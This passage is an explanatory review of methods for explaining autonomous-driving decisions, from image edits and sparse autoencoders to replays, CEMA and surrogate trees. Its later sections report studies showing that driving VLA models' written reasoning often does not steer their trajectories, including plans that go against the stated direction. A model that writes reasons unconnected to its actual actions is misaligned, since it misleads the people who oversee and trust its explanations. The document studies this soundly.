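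The dataset also shows how well a stock explanation can score. Kim and colleagues compared clips for which two annotators had described the action in identical words. The annotators' reasons for the same clip matched with a CIDEr score of 200.7. A reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 136.7, about two-thirds as much. Cars stop for a handful of common reasons, so a generator can do fairly well given only that the car is stopping.

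One alternative to relying on an onlooker's guess is to ask the driver. For *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded a driving instructor who spoke his thoughts aloud while driving through London. He usually announced what he had noticed, then what he planned to do. He also made counterfactual remarks, such as where he would have ended up if he had tried to go around a bus. This commentary is better evidence about a human driver than an onlooker's guess, but it is not evidence about a network.

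Omeiza and colleagues generated explanations by fitting decision trees to the recorded behaviour. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the path it took shows its reasons. But the driving network's reasons may be different. If the light and the car ahead usually occur together in the recordings, the tree may split on one while the network responds to the other. Only a scene with one and not the other would show that the tree's explanation is false of the network.

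### Editing the picture until the decision changes

Counterfactual images test the reasons for a network's decision by changing the scene. The standard example, which appears in both *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023) and *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), is an image with a pedestrian removed. If the network's command flips from "Stop" to "Go", the pedestrian was the reason for stopping. A method called STEEX instead changes the style of regions in the image. This might turn a red light green, but removing a pedestrian requires a different kind of edit.

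Editing the image and rerunning the network comes closer to the causal standard than a heat map or a generated sentence does, because it applies the but-for test to the network itself. The answer depends on how the network responds to the edited image, not on anyone's opinion of the scene. The edit also shows the direction of the effect, such as whether a pedestrian made the car slow down or speed up. A heat map would highlight the pedestrian the same way in either case.

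In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such edits to test six publicly released driving policies, three of them vision-language-action models. They cut the pedestrian out of real camera frames and used a program to fill the hole with a plausible background. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original and in 8.5% of the edited images. To check that the policies were not reacting to the filled-in patch, they pasted similar patches onto empty road. Those patches had between 5% and 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. They also made a second version of each image that kept the pedestrian but was darkened, tinted blue and given added noise to look like night.

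In all six policies, changing the lighting moved the plan further on average than removing the pedestrian did. Yang and colleagues then examined the 787 combinations of policy, scene and speed in which the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have come within a metre of that person. They counted a response as avoidance if putting the pedestrian back moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 cases (1.9%) qualified, and some plans moved towards the pedestrian.

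If one of these policies had braked in such a scene, "because of the pedestrian" would usually have been a bad guess at the reason. The finding is weaker evidence of how the policies would behave on a road. The cars in the recordings were mostly stationary, so Yang and colleagues gave the policies a speed of 4 or 8 m/s with the same images. The policies produced one plan for each image, and those plans were never carried out. A policy that plans again a moment later may still brake in time. One of the six had also been trained only in simulation, and the count of 15 depends on the half-metre thresholds that Yang and colleagues chose.

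Edits test only the causes that someone thinks to try. If the car braked for a shadow, an engineer could remove the pedestrian, the car ahead and the light one at a time and learn only that none of them was necessary for the braking. A heat map can help by suggesting what to test. It might highlight the shadow, and the engineer could then remove the shadow to see whether the car still brakes.

### Looking inside the network

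Editing the image shows that the pedestrian affected the decision, but not what happened inside the network. To find that out, researchers look for parts of the network's internal state that correspond to things people can name.

Single units inside a network are hard to name because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites the internal state as a combination of a few active features chosen from a larger stock, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning. The technique first became popular for language models. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied it to a planner that they had built for the purpose. It takes one front camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right), and condenses them into a list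 of 384 numbers, from which it proposes 50 trajectories and picks one. The autoencoder turns the list x into features z:

z = ReLU(TopK(W x, k)),

where W is a table of learned weights, TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negatives.

The features fell into four groups that matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. From the groups alone, Gagvani and colleagues could recover the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. But the instruction was one of the planner's inputs, so recovering it explains less about the driving than the figure suggests. They also recombined images, instructions and recent motion to test how much the features depend on the road. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other two for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds or so came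 from the instruction and the car's own motion. The split depends on which instructions and motions they chose to combine, but it fits the suspicion that part of the true reason for a decision is often what the car was already doing, such as braking.

Gagvani and colleagues then used edited images. In one scene, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop, and a few features changed sharply with it. To test whether such features cause braking, they raised them by hand without changing the image and measured how the plan changed. If a feature rises when a light turns red, and raising it makes the planner brake, that is evidence that the light affects braking through that feature, which heat maps and captions don't provide.

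The evidence for such routes is weak so far. Across edits involving red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians, the direction of a feature's response to the edit matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, compared with about half by chance. The correlation between response and effect was 0.17. An engineer trying to explain why a car braked might find a feature that reliably appears with pedestrians and report it as the reason, but these figures suggest it would be only slightly more likely than not to push the planner towards braking. To test the explanation, the engineer would have to turn that feature down in the recorded scene and see whether the car still brakes.

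## Can a rationale be based on how the system behaved in testing?

An engineer can also explain a system's driving by how it behaved in tests, without referring to the network's internals, such as its features or attention weights. For example, an engineer might say, "In tests, it brakes for pedestrians within two metres of the kerb." This describes only the system's inputs and outputs, so it would stay true if someone replaced the network with a different one that behaved identically.

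The sentence is general, but the question in the braking case is about one event. The record supports a reason for that event only if the tests covered the same scene, or very similar ones, both with and without the pedestrian. Engineers can build such a record by replaying logged scenes in simulation, fitting a simple model to the policy's decisions, or experimenting on the policy as psychologists experiment on people.

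### Three hundred replays without the pedestrian

To replay the braking case, the engineer loads the recording into a simulator, rewinds to before the car braked, deletes the pedestrian and lets the system drive. The system carries out its plan and then plans again based on the result, which it can't do in a test on single edited images.

The runs with and without the pedestrian must be otherwise identical. *CounterPlay* (2026) trains a policy by having it retry the same scene in different driving styles. The method restores the simulator's state and every simulated driver's memory before each retry, and reuses the same random numbers. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so with fresh random numbers a car might brake in one run and not in the other by chance.

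One pair of runs settles the but-for question for one exact scene. For a rule, the engineer has to vary the scene: the pedestrian's position and clothing, the car's speed, the weather. Suppose the engineer makes 300 variations, removes the pedestrian from each, and the car brakes in none. If the true chance of braking without the pedestrian is p, the chance of seeing no braking in 300 independent replays is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

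p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099 ≈ 3/300.

So for scenes like those replayed, the 95% upper limit on how often the car would brake without the pedestrian is about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same shortcut, 3/n for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication.

The replays have to be independent. If they are 30 slight variations on each of ten recordings, they may provide little more evidence than ten observations, and ten clean results only put the limit at about 26%. Running an identical scene 300 times with the same random numbers gives only one observation.

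The engineer also needs to test the same 300 scenes with the pedestrian left in. If the car brakes in 290 of those and in none of the scenes without the pedestrian, "because of the pedestrian" is well supported. But that result should alarm the engineer here, because the car ahead is still braking and the light is still amber when the pedestrian is removed, and a car that never brakes for either has a serious fault. A sound system would brake in most of the 300 scenes without the pedestrian, and the engineer would then have to remove the other causes too.

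### CEMA: changing everything at once

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that varies the whole scene instead of deleting one object at a time. In the main example, a vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down. The self-driving car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why.

CEMA simulates 100 alternative futures from a moment before the lane change. In each, it randomly picks a destination and path for every other vehicle, favouring those the car's planner rates as likely. Gyevnar and colleagues adjusted the odds so that unlikely behaviour would also appear. If the planner gives one of three options a probability of zero, the adjustment raises it to about 8%.

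The car changes lanes in some of these futures and not in others. To find a purpose, CEMA compares the average outcomes of the two groups:

effect on r = E[r | lane change] − E[r | no lane change],

where r is one of the things the planner scores, such as collisions, acceleration or time to the destination. Time showed the largest difference, so CEMA answered, "It will decrease the time to goal." To find an outside cause, it describes the other vehicles by yes-or-no features, such as whether they decelerate, and fits a logistic regression, a formula that predicts from those features whether the lane change happens. The features with the largest weights go into the explanation. Here they were that the other vehicle had cut in and that it was slowing down, which CEMA traced to a right turn.

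Varying everything at once helps with overdetermined decisions, where removing one cause changes nothing. The network that brakes for either a pedestrian stepping out or an amber light is an example. If each occurs independently in half of the simulated futures, the pedestrian raises the chance of braking from 50% to 100%, because without the pedestrian the car brakes only when the light is amber. The light has the same effect, so both show up as causes. But the size of an effect depends on the mix of futures. If the light were amber in 90% of them, the pedestrian would raise the chance of braking only from 90% to 100% and would look like a minor cause.

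Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenes, including a roundabout and a merge into a queue. The causes it identified matched those in explanations by the planner's developers, even after the lane-change scene grew to 20 vehicles with 180 features, most of them irrelevant. CEMA also found the right causes with very few simulated futures. In a survey, 200 people rated its explanations on average at least as highly as some of the best written by other people, which is evidence that CEMA's explanations are plausible.

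The evidence that CEMA's explanations are true is weaker. It covers only four scenes, and agreement with an expert is an indirect check. A harder test would be to plant a fault in the planner, such as braking for parked vans, and see whether CEMA reports it. One of CEMA's features could also confuse cause and effect. "Slower than us" depends on the car's own speed, so if changing lanes lets the car speed up, the other vehicle may be slower as a result.

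CEMA must be able to return the whole scene to an earlier state and run it forward again, using a model that assigns probabilities to what everyone might do next. It does not need access to a network's weights. In these experiments, the model came from the planner, IGP2, which predicts where other vehicles are going and searches among named manoeuvres for the best-scoring sequence. This makes IGP2 far easier to interpret than an end-to-end system. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that a trained policy could supply the model instead. For a network that drives from camera images, though, the simulator would also have to produce new images at every step.

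Explanations that cite a purpose would be harder to extend to a network trained by imitation. IGP2 calculates the time to the destination, so "to save time" describes a factor in its decision, but an imitation-trained network may never have taken travel time into account.

A successor called AXIS needs less access. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model query the simulator with commands such as "remove vehicle 1" or "what if vehicle 1 turns?" and then write the explanation. The simulator only has to override a vehicle's behaviour and continue running. Another language model graded the explanations for ten scenes by comparing them with an expert's account. On a five-point scale for correctness, explanations with AXIS scored 0.23 to 0.64 points higher than those the same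 models wrote without a simulator. The comparison favours AXIS, because Gyevnár and colleagues kept its best-scoring explanation from up to ten rounds but made no such selection for the models without a simulator.

### Fitting a readable model

A replay explains one scene at a time. To get a rule that covers many scenes, researchers train a surrogate, a second model simple enough to read, to copy the policy's decisions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, the standard method. In VIPER, the trained network labels situations with the action it would take, and a decision tree learns from those labels.

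*Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) gives two rules from a tree fitted to a simulated motorway driver. They use time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit something in a given direction:

- If it is below 7.34 to the left, 5.96 ahead and 9.64 to the right, move right.
- If it is below 10.48 to the left, 4.23 ahead and 3.5 to the right, move left.

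These apparent reasons can conflict. With 5 seconds to the left, 4 ahead and 3 to the right, both rules apply and give opposite answers. The branches of a decision tree cannot overlap, so the published rules must be missing some conditions. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* acknowledges "a considerable level of simplification".

Keeping every condition makes the tree hard to read. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as one kind of tree gets deeper, its performance approaches the network's, but people find it harder to interpret. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) report on a tree with 100 end points and up to 18 questions on the way to each. Even at that size, it chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test situations.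 That action was almost always among the tree's top three choices, but this isn't very reassuring for driving, where "brake" and "keep going" could both be among the three.

Even a high match rate can mislead. Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 recorded moments of city driving, a pedestrian steps out and the network brakes. A surrogate tree that ignores pedestrians but copies the network everywhere else matches it 99.5% of the time, yet it is wrong in exactly the cases people would ask about. The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose instead that the network fails to brake in three of the 50 cases, and the tree smooths over those exceptions and brakes in all of them. The tree's rule, "it brakes for pedestrians", then makes the car seem safer than it is. An engineer who uses a surrogate should at least report the match rate separately for dangerous situations.

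*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes judging a surrogate by its match rate, its performance and its number of adjustable parameters. It leaves better measures of closed-loop behaviour to future work. In a closed loop, each action affects what the system encounters next, so a surrogate that brakes slightly late may soon be in a situation the network would never have reached.

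A surrogate that matches the decision may still give the wrong reason, and *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a path through the tree only as rules with which the agent "may" have reasoned. CEMA's lead author advises against surrogate-based explanations altogether in *Cars that Explain*, an Agents Lab blog post. That advice seems too strict if people use the surrogate to make forecasts. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) builds small trees of the policy's likely next actions from its current situation, with numerical predictions, so anyone can see that the tree was wrong if the policy does something else.

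### Experimenting on the driver

Psychologists have long studied the mind without being able to look inside it. They varied how they presented a row of digits, counted people's errors, and found that people remember the digits better in groups. They built useful models of memory from many such results. A driving network is in some ways easier to study, because it does not get tired and testers can show it the same scene a thousand times, using a fresh copy each time so that it has no memory of earlier tests.

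To test the two-metre rule, an engineer could place a pedestrian at half-metre steps from the kerb, at several car speeds, facing the road or facing away. If the car always brakes for a pedestrian within two metres of the kerb and never for one farther away, the rule holds. If the limit drops to one metre when the pedestrian wears dark clothes, the rule needs an exception.

Such experiments can also explain a low collision rate. Yang and colleagues, who found little avoidance of pedestrians in their tests with edited images, also measured how far each policy planned to drive. One policy, DiffusionDrive, planned only half the distance the human had driven. At an assumed speed of 8 m/s, its plans collided with the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases when the pedestrian was visible and 9.2% when the pedestrian was missing from the image. Its collision rate was low mainly because it planned short distances,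 so the natural rationale, "It keeps clear because it sees pedestrians", would have been mostly false.

They also tested whether such findings hold in another city. They wrote down seven predictions based on 88 frames recorded in Boston, then checked them on 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Four predictions held. The policies ranked in the same order, for example in how far they planned to drive, but only 60% of the measured values stayed within the margins of error from Boston. A rationale such as "this version brakes earlier than the last one" may therefore be more likely to hold in a new city than "it brakes within two metres".

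Some findings need far more data than others. Yang and colleagues needed at most 14 frames to establish that their lighting change changed a policy's plan more than the pedestrian did. They estimated that, for most policies, it would take between 57 and 1,326 frames to establish whether the policy responded to danger at all, because few frames call for a reaction.

### From the test to the road

The 1% limit applies only to scenes like the 300 tested. If those all show dry streets in daylight, the limit doesn't apply to rain at night or to a child on a scooter. It is also loose by the standards of road safety. If the car brakes in all 300 replays with the pedestrian present, then by the same calculation it could still miss up to one pedestrian in a hundred. Lowering that to one in a million would take three million replays without a miss.

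Simulation brings its own errors. The system receives different observations than it would on the road, and the world responds differently to its actions (*Sim2Real-AD*, 2026). Better images can reduce the difference in observations. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns real recordings into simulations, using images reconstructed from them. In a test on one urban scenario, an end-to-end model's behaviour was closer to the real recording in these simulations than in a simulation-only baseline.

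NVIDIA has built a simulator that generates its video with a neural network. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that driving policies ranked in the same order by incidents there as in a simulator reconstructed from recordings, and treats this as direct evidence that the generated world can stand in for the real one. Matching rankings may be enough for choosing between policies, but a rationale also needs evidence of why a policy acted as it did. A policy could keep its rank while braking for the pedestrian in one simulator and for the pedestrian's shadow in the other.

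Deleting a pedestrian also makes the simulation diverge quickly from its recording. After two seconds, a car that holds 40 km/h is 8 metres ahead of one that braked at 4 m/s², and the recording has no images from that position. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* includes a test of how realistic the video stays as the car moves further from its recorded path, and anyone who relies on a replay should ask for the result at the distance that replay reaches.

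Test results can depend on the simulated pedestrians as well as the images. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) tested two driving systems with different simulated pedestrians. With a pedestrian model called COMMOTIONS, neither system had a collision at any arrival time tested. The pedestrian built into the simulator CARLA often stepped out in front of one of the systems when the car was only 6 seconds away, and some encounters ended in a collision or a very near miss. The rationale "In tests, it stops in time for pedestrians" could therefore be true with one simulated pedestrian and false with the other.

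### After a software update

The 300 replays are evidence about the software version that drove them. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so an update meant to improve motorway merging might also change how the car responds to someone at the kerb. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem during their study. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5 after they had settled their predictions, and they used it in place of Alpamayo-R1. They excluded the new model from the test of those predictions because they had measured it in both cities at once.

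Stored replays make retesting fairly easy, but the engineer has to do it. If 30 of the 300 replays are run on the new version and the car brakes in none, the upper limit on that version's braking rate is about 10%. The old result can lower that limit only if there is a separate reason to think that the update did not change this behaviour.

In a very small system, engineers can trace how training changed the behaviour. *D'BEAST* (2026) deals with a driving agent that stores what it has learned in a table instead of a network. The method logs every training update, then rebuilds the table without the agent's bad experiences, so an engineer can see what those experiences contributed. However, the rebuilt table still does not show how the agent would have explored without them.

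With its conditions written out, the rationale might read "this version brakes for pedestrians within two metres of the kerb, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h". That is narrower than "it saw the pedestrian", but anyone with the same version, a test track and a dummy can test it, for example by placing the dummy 1.5 metres from the kerb. If the car doesn't brake, the rule is wrong as stated, and any explanation of a past stop that relied on it needs to be re-examined.

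## When a driving model writes out its reasoning, does the reasoning steer the car?

A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model writes a reason for its decision, so no one has to replay a scene or edit an image to get one. It might write "slow down for the car ahead" and then output a trajectory that slows down. Because the sentence comes first, it looks like the cause of the trajectory. Several research groups have tested this by removing or changing the sentence and measuring the effect on the trajectory.

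### From the sentence to the path

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, which link text to trajectory in three ways.

AutoVLA, a research model, generates its reasoning and the car's trajectory as one sequence. Its language model produces the reasoning piece by piece, then builds the trajectory the same way from a fixed list of short movements. Each new piece can depend on everything before it, including the images, the text and data about the car's motion.

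In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, a language model writes a single sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A second module then produces a trajectory by refining random numbers step by step. This module uses the language model's internal state, which reflects the images as well as the sentence.

ORION, another research model, has the loosest link between its written reasoning and the car's trajectory. It answers a series of questions about the scene in words, but its planner receives a list of numbers that the language model computes at a special "planning" position, not the words themselves. The text can affect the trajectory only by affecting those numbers.

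The developers of these models make strong claims for the reasoning text. The subtitle of the Alpamayo-R1 paper refers to "bridging reasoning and action prediction", and that of the ORION paper to "vision-language instructed action generation". Manalu and colleagues list the Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA papers among those that present generated reasoning as a way to make driving decisions interpretable. Tang and colleagues are more careful. They warn about after-the-fact rationales in models that describe the scene before acting, and ORION is their example of such models.

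A driving model can write out its reasoning before it produces a trajectory and still not use that reasoning, because training may never force it to. Each training example contains images, the car's recent motion, a text and the recorded path. The text describes what the driver did, so most of what it could contribute to predicting the path is already in the images or the motion. Suppose the car has slowed from 40 to 36 km/h in the last half-second. The model can predict the next few metres quite accurately by extending that motion, whereas "slow down for the car ahead" fits a gentle slowing and a hard stop equally well. Ignoring the text therefore hardly increases the trajectory error. The model will still learn to write good text, because training rewards that separately.

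### Planning without the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, measured how much a model's performance drops when it doesn't reason in words. They built a training set of about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. Each example has camera images, text listing the car's speed, recent positions and navigation goal, a written chain of reasoning, and the path the human driver took. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning. It was given the driver's future path but instructed to write as if it were predicting, so the reasons are an onlooker's explanations, like those in BDD-X.

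Song and colleagues then trained several versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, leaving out the reasoning or some of the inputs, and tested them in up to 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. Over three seconds of simulated driving, the full version scored 92.4, a version that wrote no reasoning scored 92.6, and one with neither reasoning nor images scored 92.5. A version that kept the images and reasoning but lost the navigation goal, the car's speed and its past positions scored 79.2, and its collision rate rose from 2.2% to 6.6%. Its score for how closely its plans matched the human driver's fell from 92.6 to 54.6.

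A model that cannot see a red light or a pedestrian should not drive as well as one that can, so its equal score partly reflects how the test works. Over three seconds, most recorded drivers carry on with what they were already doing, and Song and colleagues themselves argue that the usual scores reward a model for doing the same.

The large drop is also weaker evidence against the reasoning text than it looks, because even a model that planned strictly from its own reasoning would need to know the car's speed. A still image doesn't show that speed, and after three seconds a car travelling at 10 m/s is 15 metres ahead of one travelling at 5 m/s. The better evidence is that leaving the text out made so little difference.

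Manalu and colleagues object that this compares separately trained models. One model might rely on its reasoning even though another, trained without any, does just as well. But in the current version of their paper, Song and colleagues also tested a single model. They replaced the driving decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model plan. Its simulated driving score fell from 92.4 to 92.2. If the car had carried out the wrong decisions, the score should have dropped sharply.

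They also gave a model false information about its own motion. When they added a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the forward speed, the end of the planned path shifted by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far as that sideways speed would have carried the car. In another test they mirrored the car's past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The plan switched sides, but in every case they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction. The car's past motion explained this model's plan better than the reasons it wrote.

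### Editing the model's own words

Manalu and colleagues adapted a method from research on language models, where experimenters edit a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. They let each driving model write its text, changed the text, and had the model compute a new trajectory from the same images, motion and instructions. They made five kinds of edit:

- Delete removes the text.
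- Filler replaces it with full stops and line breaks of the same length.
- Swap puts in a decision sentence that the model wrote for another scene.
- Mistake has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" past a truck on the right to "nudge right" past a truck on the left.
- Negate uses a fixed template to deny the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes "there is no need to stop".

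For the last three, a second language model sorted the decisions by speed and direction so that the new decision would differ from the old one in speed, direction, or both.

A model might also react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues paraphrased each text and measured how far the paraphrase moved the path. Write a(own) for the trajectory after the model's own text, a(T) for the trajectory after edit T, and D for the distance between two trajectories. The effect of the edit in one scene is

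Δ(T) = D(a(T), a(own)) − D(a(paraphrase), a(own)).

A value of zero means that the edit moved the path no further than a harmless rewording did. For D they used the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of the two trajectories. For scale, they also blanked the camera images and measured how far that moved the path. The results, in metres, were:

| Model and test set | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
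|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

DriveLM here means 799 scenes from Boston and Singapore, and PhysicalAI-AV means 349 driving events from an NVIDIA dataset.

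In the first row, deleting AutoVLA's text moved its path 0.450 metres further than a paraphrase did, which is 19% of the 2.37 metres from blanking the cameras. Replacing the decision with one from another scene moved the path only 0.012 metres further than a paraphrase, or about 0.5% of the camera effect. Replacing the text with full stops disrupted the path nearly as much as deleting it. So AutoVLA's path depends on having words there, but hardly on whether the decision was written for the current scene.

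The swap and the deletion aren't quite comparable. The swap changed only the text that gives the reason for the action, while the deletion also removed the rest of AutoVLA's reasoning, which may account for some of its effect. The content of the reasoning does have some influence, since the mistake edit had an effect 8% as large as the camera effect.

ORION's row looks similar, and the mistake edit moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase did. But here the edit changed the justification that ORION writes after its recommended action and left the recommendation unchanged. A planner that followed the recommendation exactly could have produced the same result. The row is good evidence that ORION's justification has little effect on its path, but weak evidence about the rest of its text.

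Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence moved its path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did. A wrong sentence moved the path further than a paraphrase by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, depending on the edit, so the sentence's content does affect this model's path. Alpamayo-R1 reacted strongly only to the mistake edit. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two models have the same architecture, but the R1 model they tested had learned only from examples, while 1.5 had also gone through reinforcement learning. If so, the further training alone raised the effect of a swapped decision from 0.070 to 0.475 metres.

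Blanking the cameras leaves the car's recent motion in place, so the camera figure isn't the largest change possible, and the 19% isn't the text's share of the decision. Another way to judge the effect is to compare it with how far the path would move if the car followed the text. Over the six seconds or so of an Alpamayo trajectory, a car that slows gently, at 1 m/s², instead of holding its speed ends up 18 metres further back, and is 6 metres back on average. The 0.639-metre change is about a tenth of that average. A sideways nudge would move the path far less, perhaps half a metre. The published averages mix slowing with sideways moves, so they could come from a slight response in every scene, or from the car following the text fully in a few scenes and not at all in the others.

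Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that the model's text had named as its reason, in 157 instances for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, and then ran the models again. The new text never treated the missing object as still there, so the text does respond to the scene. However, the planned path did not always fit the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 changed from nudging right because of a stopped truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but planned nearly the same path both times. Manalu and colleagues judged these mismatches by eye and give no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

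### Writing "left" and going right

A simpler check needs no edits. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model had written that it would go left or right and checked which side its trajectory ended on. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's trajectory matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. Tossing a coin for each of 155 scenes would produce between about 65 and 90 matches 95% of the time, so Alpamayo 1.5 did no better than chance.

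There is a serious objection to this figure. When Alpamayo writes "nudge left", it means left within the lane. Manalu and colleagues took the side from the sideways position of the endpoint, apparently as seen from the car at the start, and describe no correction for the shape of the road. A car at 36 km/h covers 60 metres in six seconds. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, the lane itself moves sideways by about

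60² / (2 × 500) = 3.6 metres.

A car that follows its written reasoning and moves half a metre to the left in its lane will still end up 3.1 metres to the right of where it was pointing, so the check will count it as a contradiction. The car may also have passed the truck and returned to the middle of its lane before the six seconds end.

Bends in the road would push the match rate towards one half whether or not the car followed the stated reasoning, so 71 matches out of 155 could come from a model whose reasoning has no effect on its driving, or from one that follows its reasoning on winding roads. Manalu and colleagues also report that the median endpoints of "left" and "right" trajectories were only 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo 1.5, against 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM. This does not establish that Alpamayo 1.5 contradicts its reasoning half the time. If left and right bends were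 equally common in both groups, their effects should roughly cancel and leave the nudges visible, but when bends scatter the endpoints by several metres, a difference of a metre can easily be lost in a sample of 155.

Measuring the endpoint from the centre of the lane would answer the objection. So would comparing two trajectories from the same scene, one computed after "nudge left" and one after "nudge right", because both would follow the same bend. The mistake edit already produces such pairs. For Alpamayo 1.5, it moved the endpoint 2.09 metres further than a paraphrase did, but this figure doesn't include direction, so we can't tell from it whether the car moved to the side the new sentence named.

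AutoVLA's 187 matches don't prove that its text controls its driving either. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with the images, and an instruction to turn left can produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. The seven-metre gap suggests that many of these scenes were turns at junctions, where left relative to the lane is also left relative to the car. On the same scenes, replacing the stated decision with a different one moved AutoVLA's path hardly further than rewording it did. An observer who only compared text with trajectory would trust AutoVLA's explanations more than Alpamayo 1.5's, although the content of Alpamayo's text has more influence on its driving.

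### Contradictory reasons at a green light

A model's text could also be wrong about the scene. Chembu and colleagues created CausalDriveBench to test this. It has 7,285 questions about real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, or which visible objects didn't affect what it did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a graph of causes for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts. In a later check of 365 questions, an independent annotator disagreed with three of the answers.

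Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general ones. Guessing would have given 45.8%. The general model Cosmos-Reason-2 had the best score, 70.6%, and the best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%. Four driving models scored below chance, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9%. Scores this low may reflect unreadable answers rather than poor reasoning, because the researchers counted every answer that their program could not read as wrong. They attributed ORION's 0% on multiple-choice questions to its output format.

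The questions are about the human driver, so we cannot tell from the scores what makes the model itself act. Across the 13 models, the scores had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths. Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan for altered circumstances, such as a light that had turned red. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of these cases. Alpamayo 1.5 moved its path appropriately in 16.8%, and in 57.4% its written answer did not match the reference.

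For a more direct test, Chembu and colleagues chose one scene, in which the car accelerates straight ahead through a green light, and gave five false texts in turn to four models, two of them driving models. One text warned of a pedestrian approaching the crossing, one announced a red light and ordered immediate braking, and the others called for accelerating, turning left and turning right. If the text steered the car, each model's five paths should have been clearly different. Alpamayo 1.5's paths lay on top of one another, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's past motion. OpenREAD, the other driving model, ignored the false texts as long as it had images. Its paths spread out only when the researchers hid the images, and spread most when they hid the motion data too.

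Chembu and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning does not steer the car. For Alpamayo 1.5, this conflicts with the sentence edits, which had effects of up to 19%. Part of the conflict comes from measurement, because a shift of 0.6 metres on a 60-metre path is hard to see in a plot. The scenes also differ. An open junction with a green light leaves little doubt about what to do, but a lane with a stopped truck in it allows more than one sensible path, so a sentence might affect which one the model chooses. Finally, only Manalu and colleagues ran Alpamayo on recordings in the format it was built for.

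Oddly, the five texts in the single-scene test made no difference even when the images and motion were hidden and the text was the model's only description of the scene. Perhaps Alpamayo 1.5 never learned to plan from words alone, or perhaps the inserted text never reached the module that computes the trajectory. In the other study the edits did move the path, so the text must have reached that module. That study is the better evidence that the text has some influence, because it covered 349 events, with three runs of each and a control for wording. The green-light scene is still a useful warning about how small the influence can be, since an instruction to brake at once produced no visible braking.

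### Where the wrong words do change the answer

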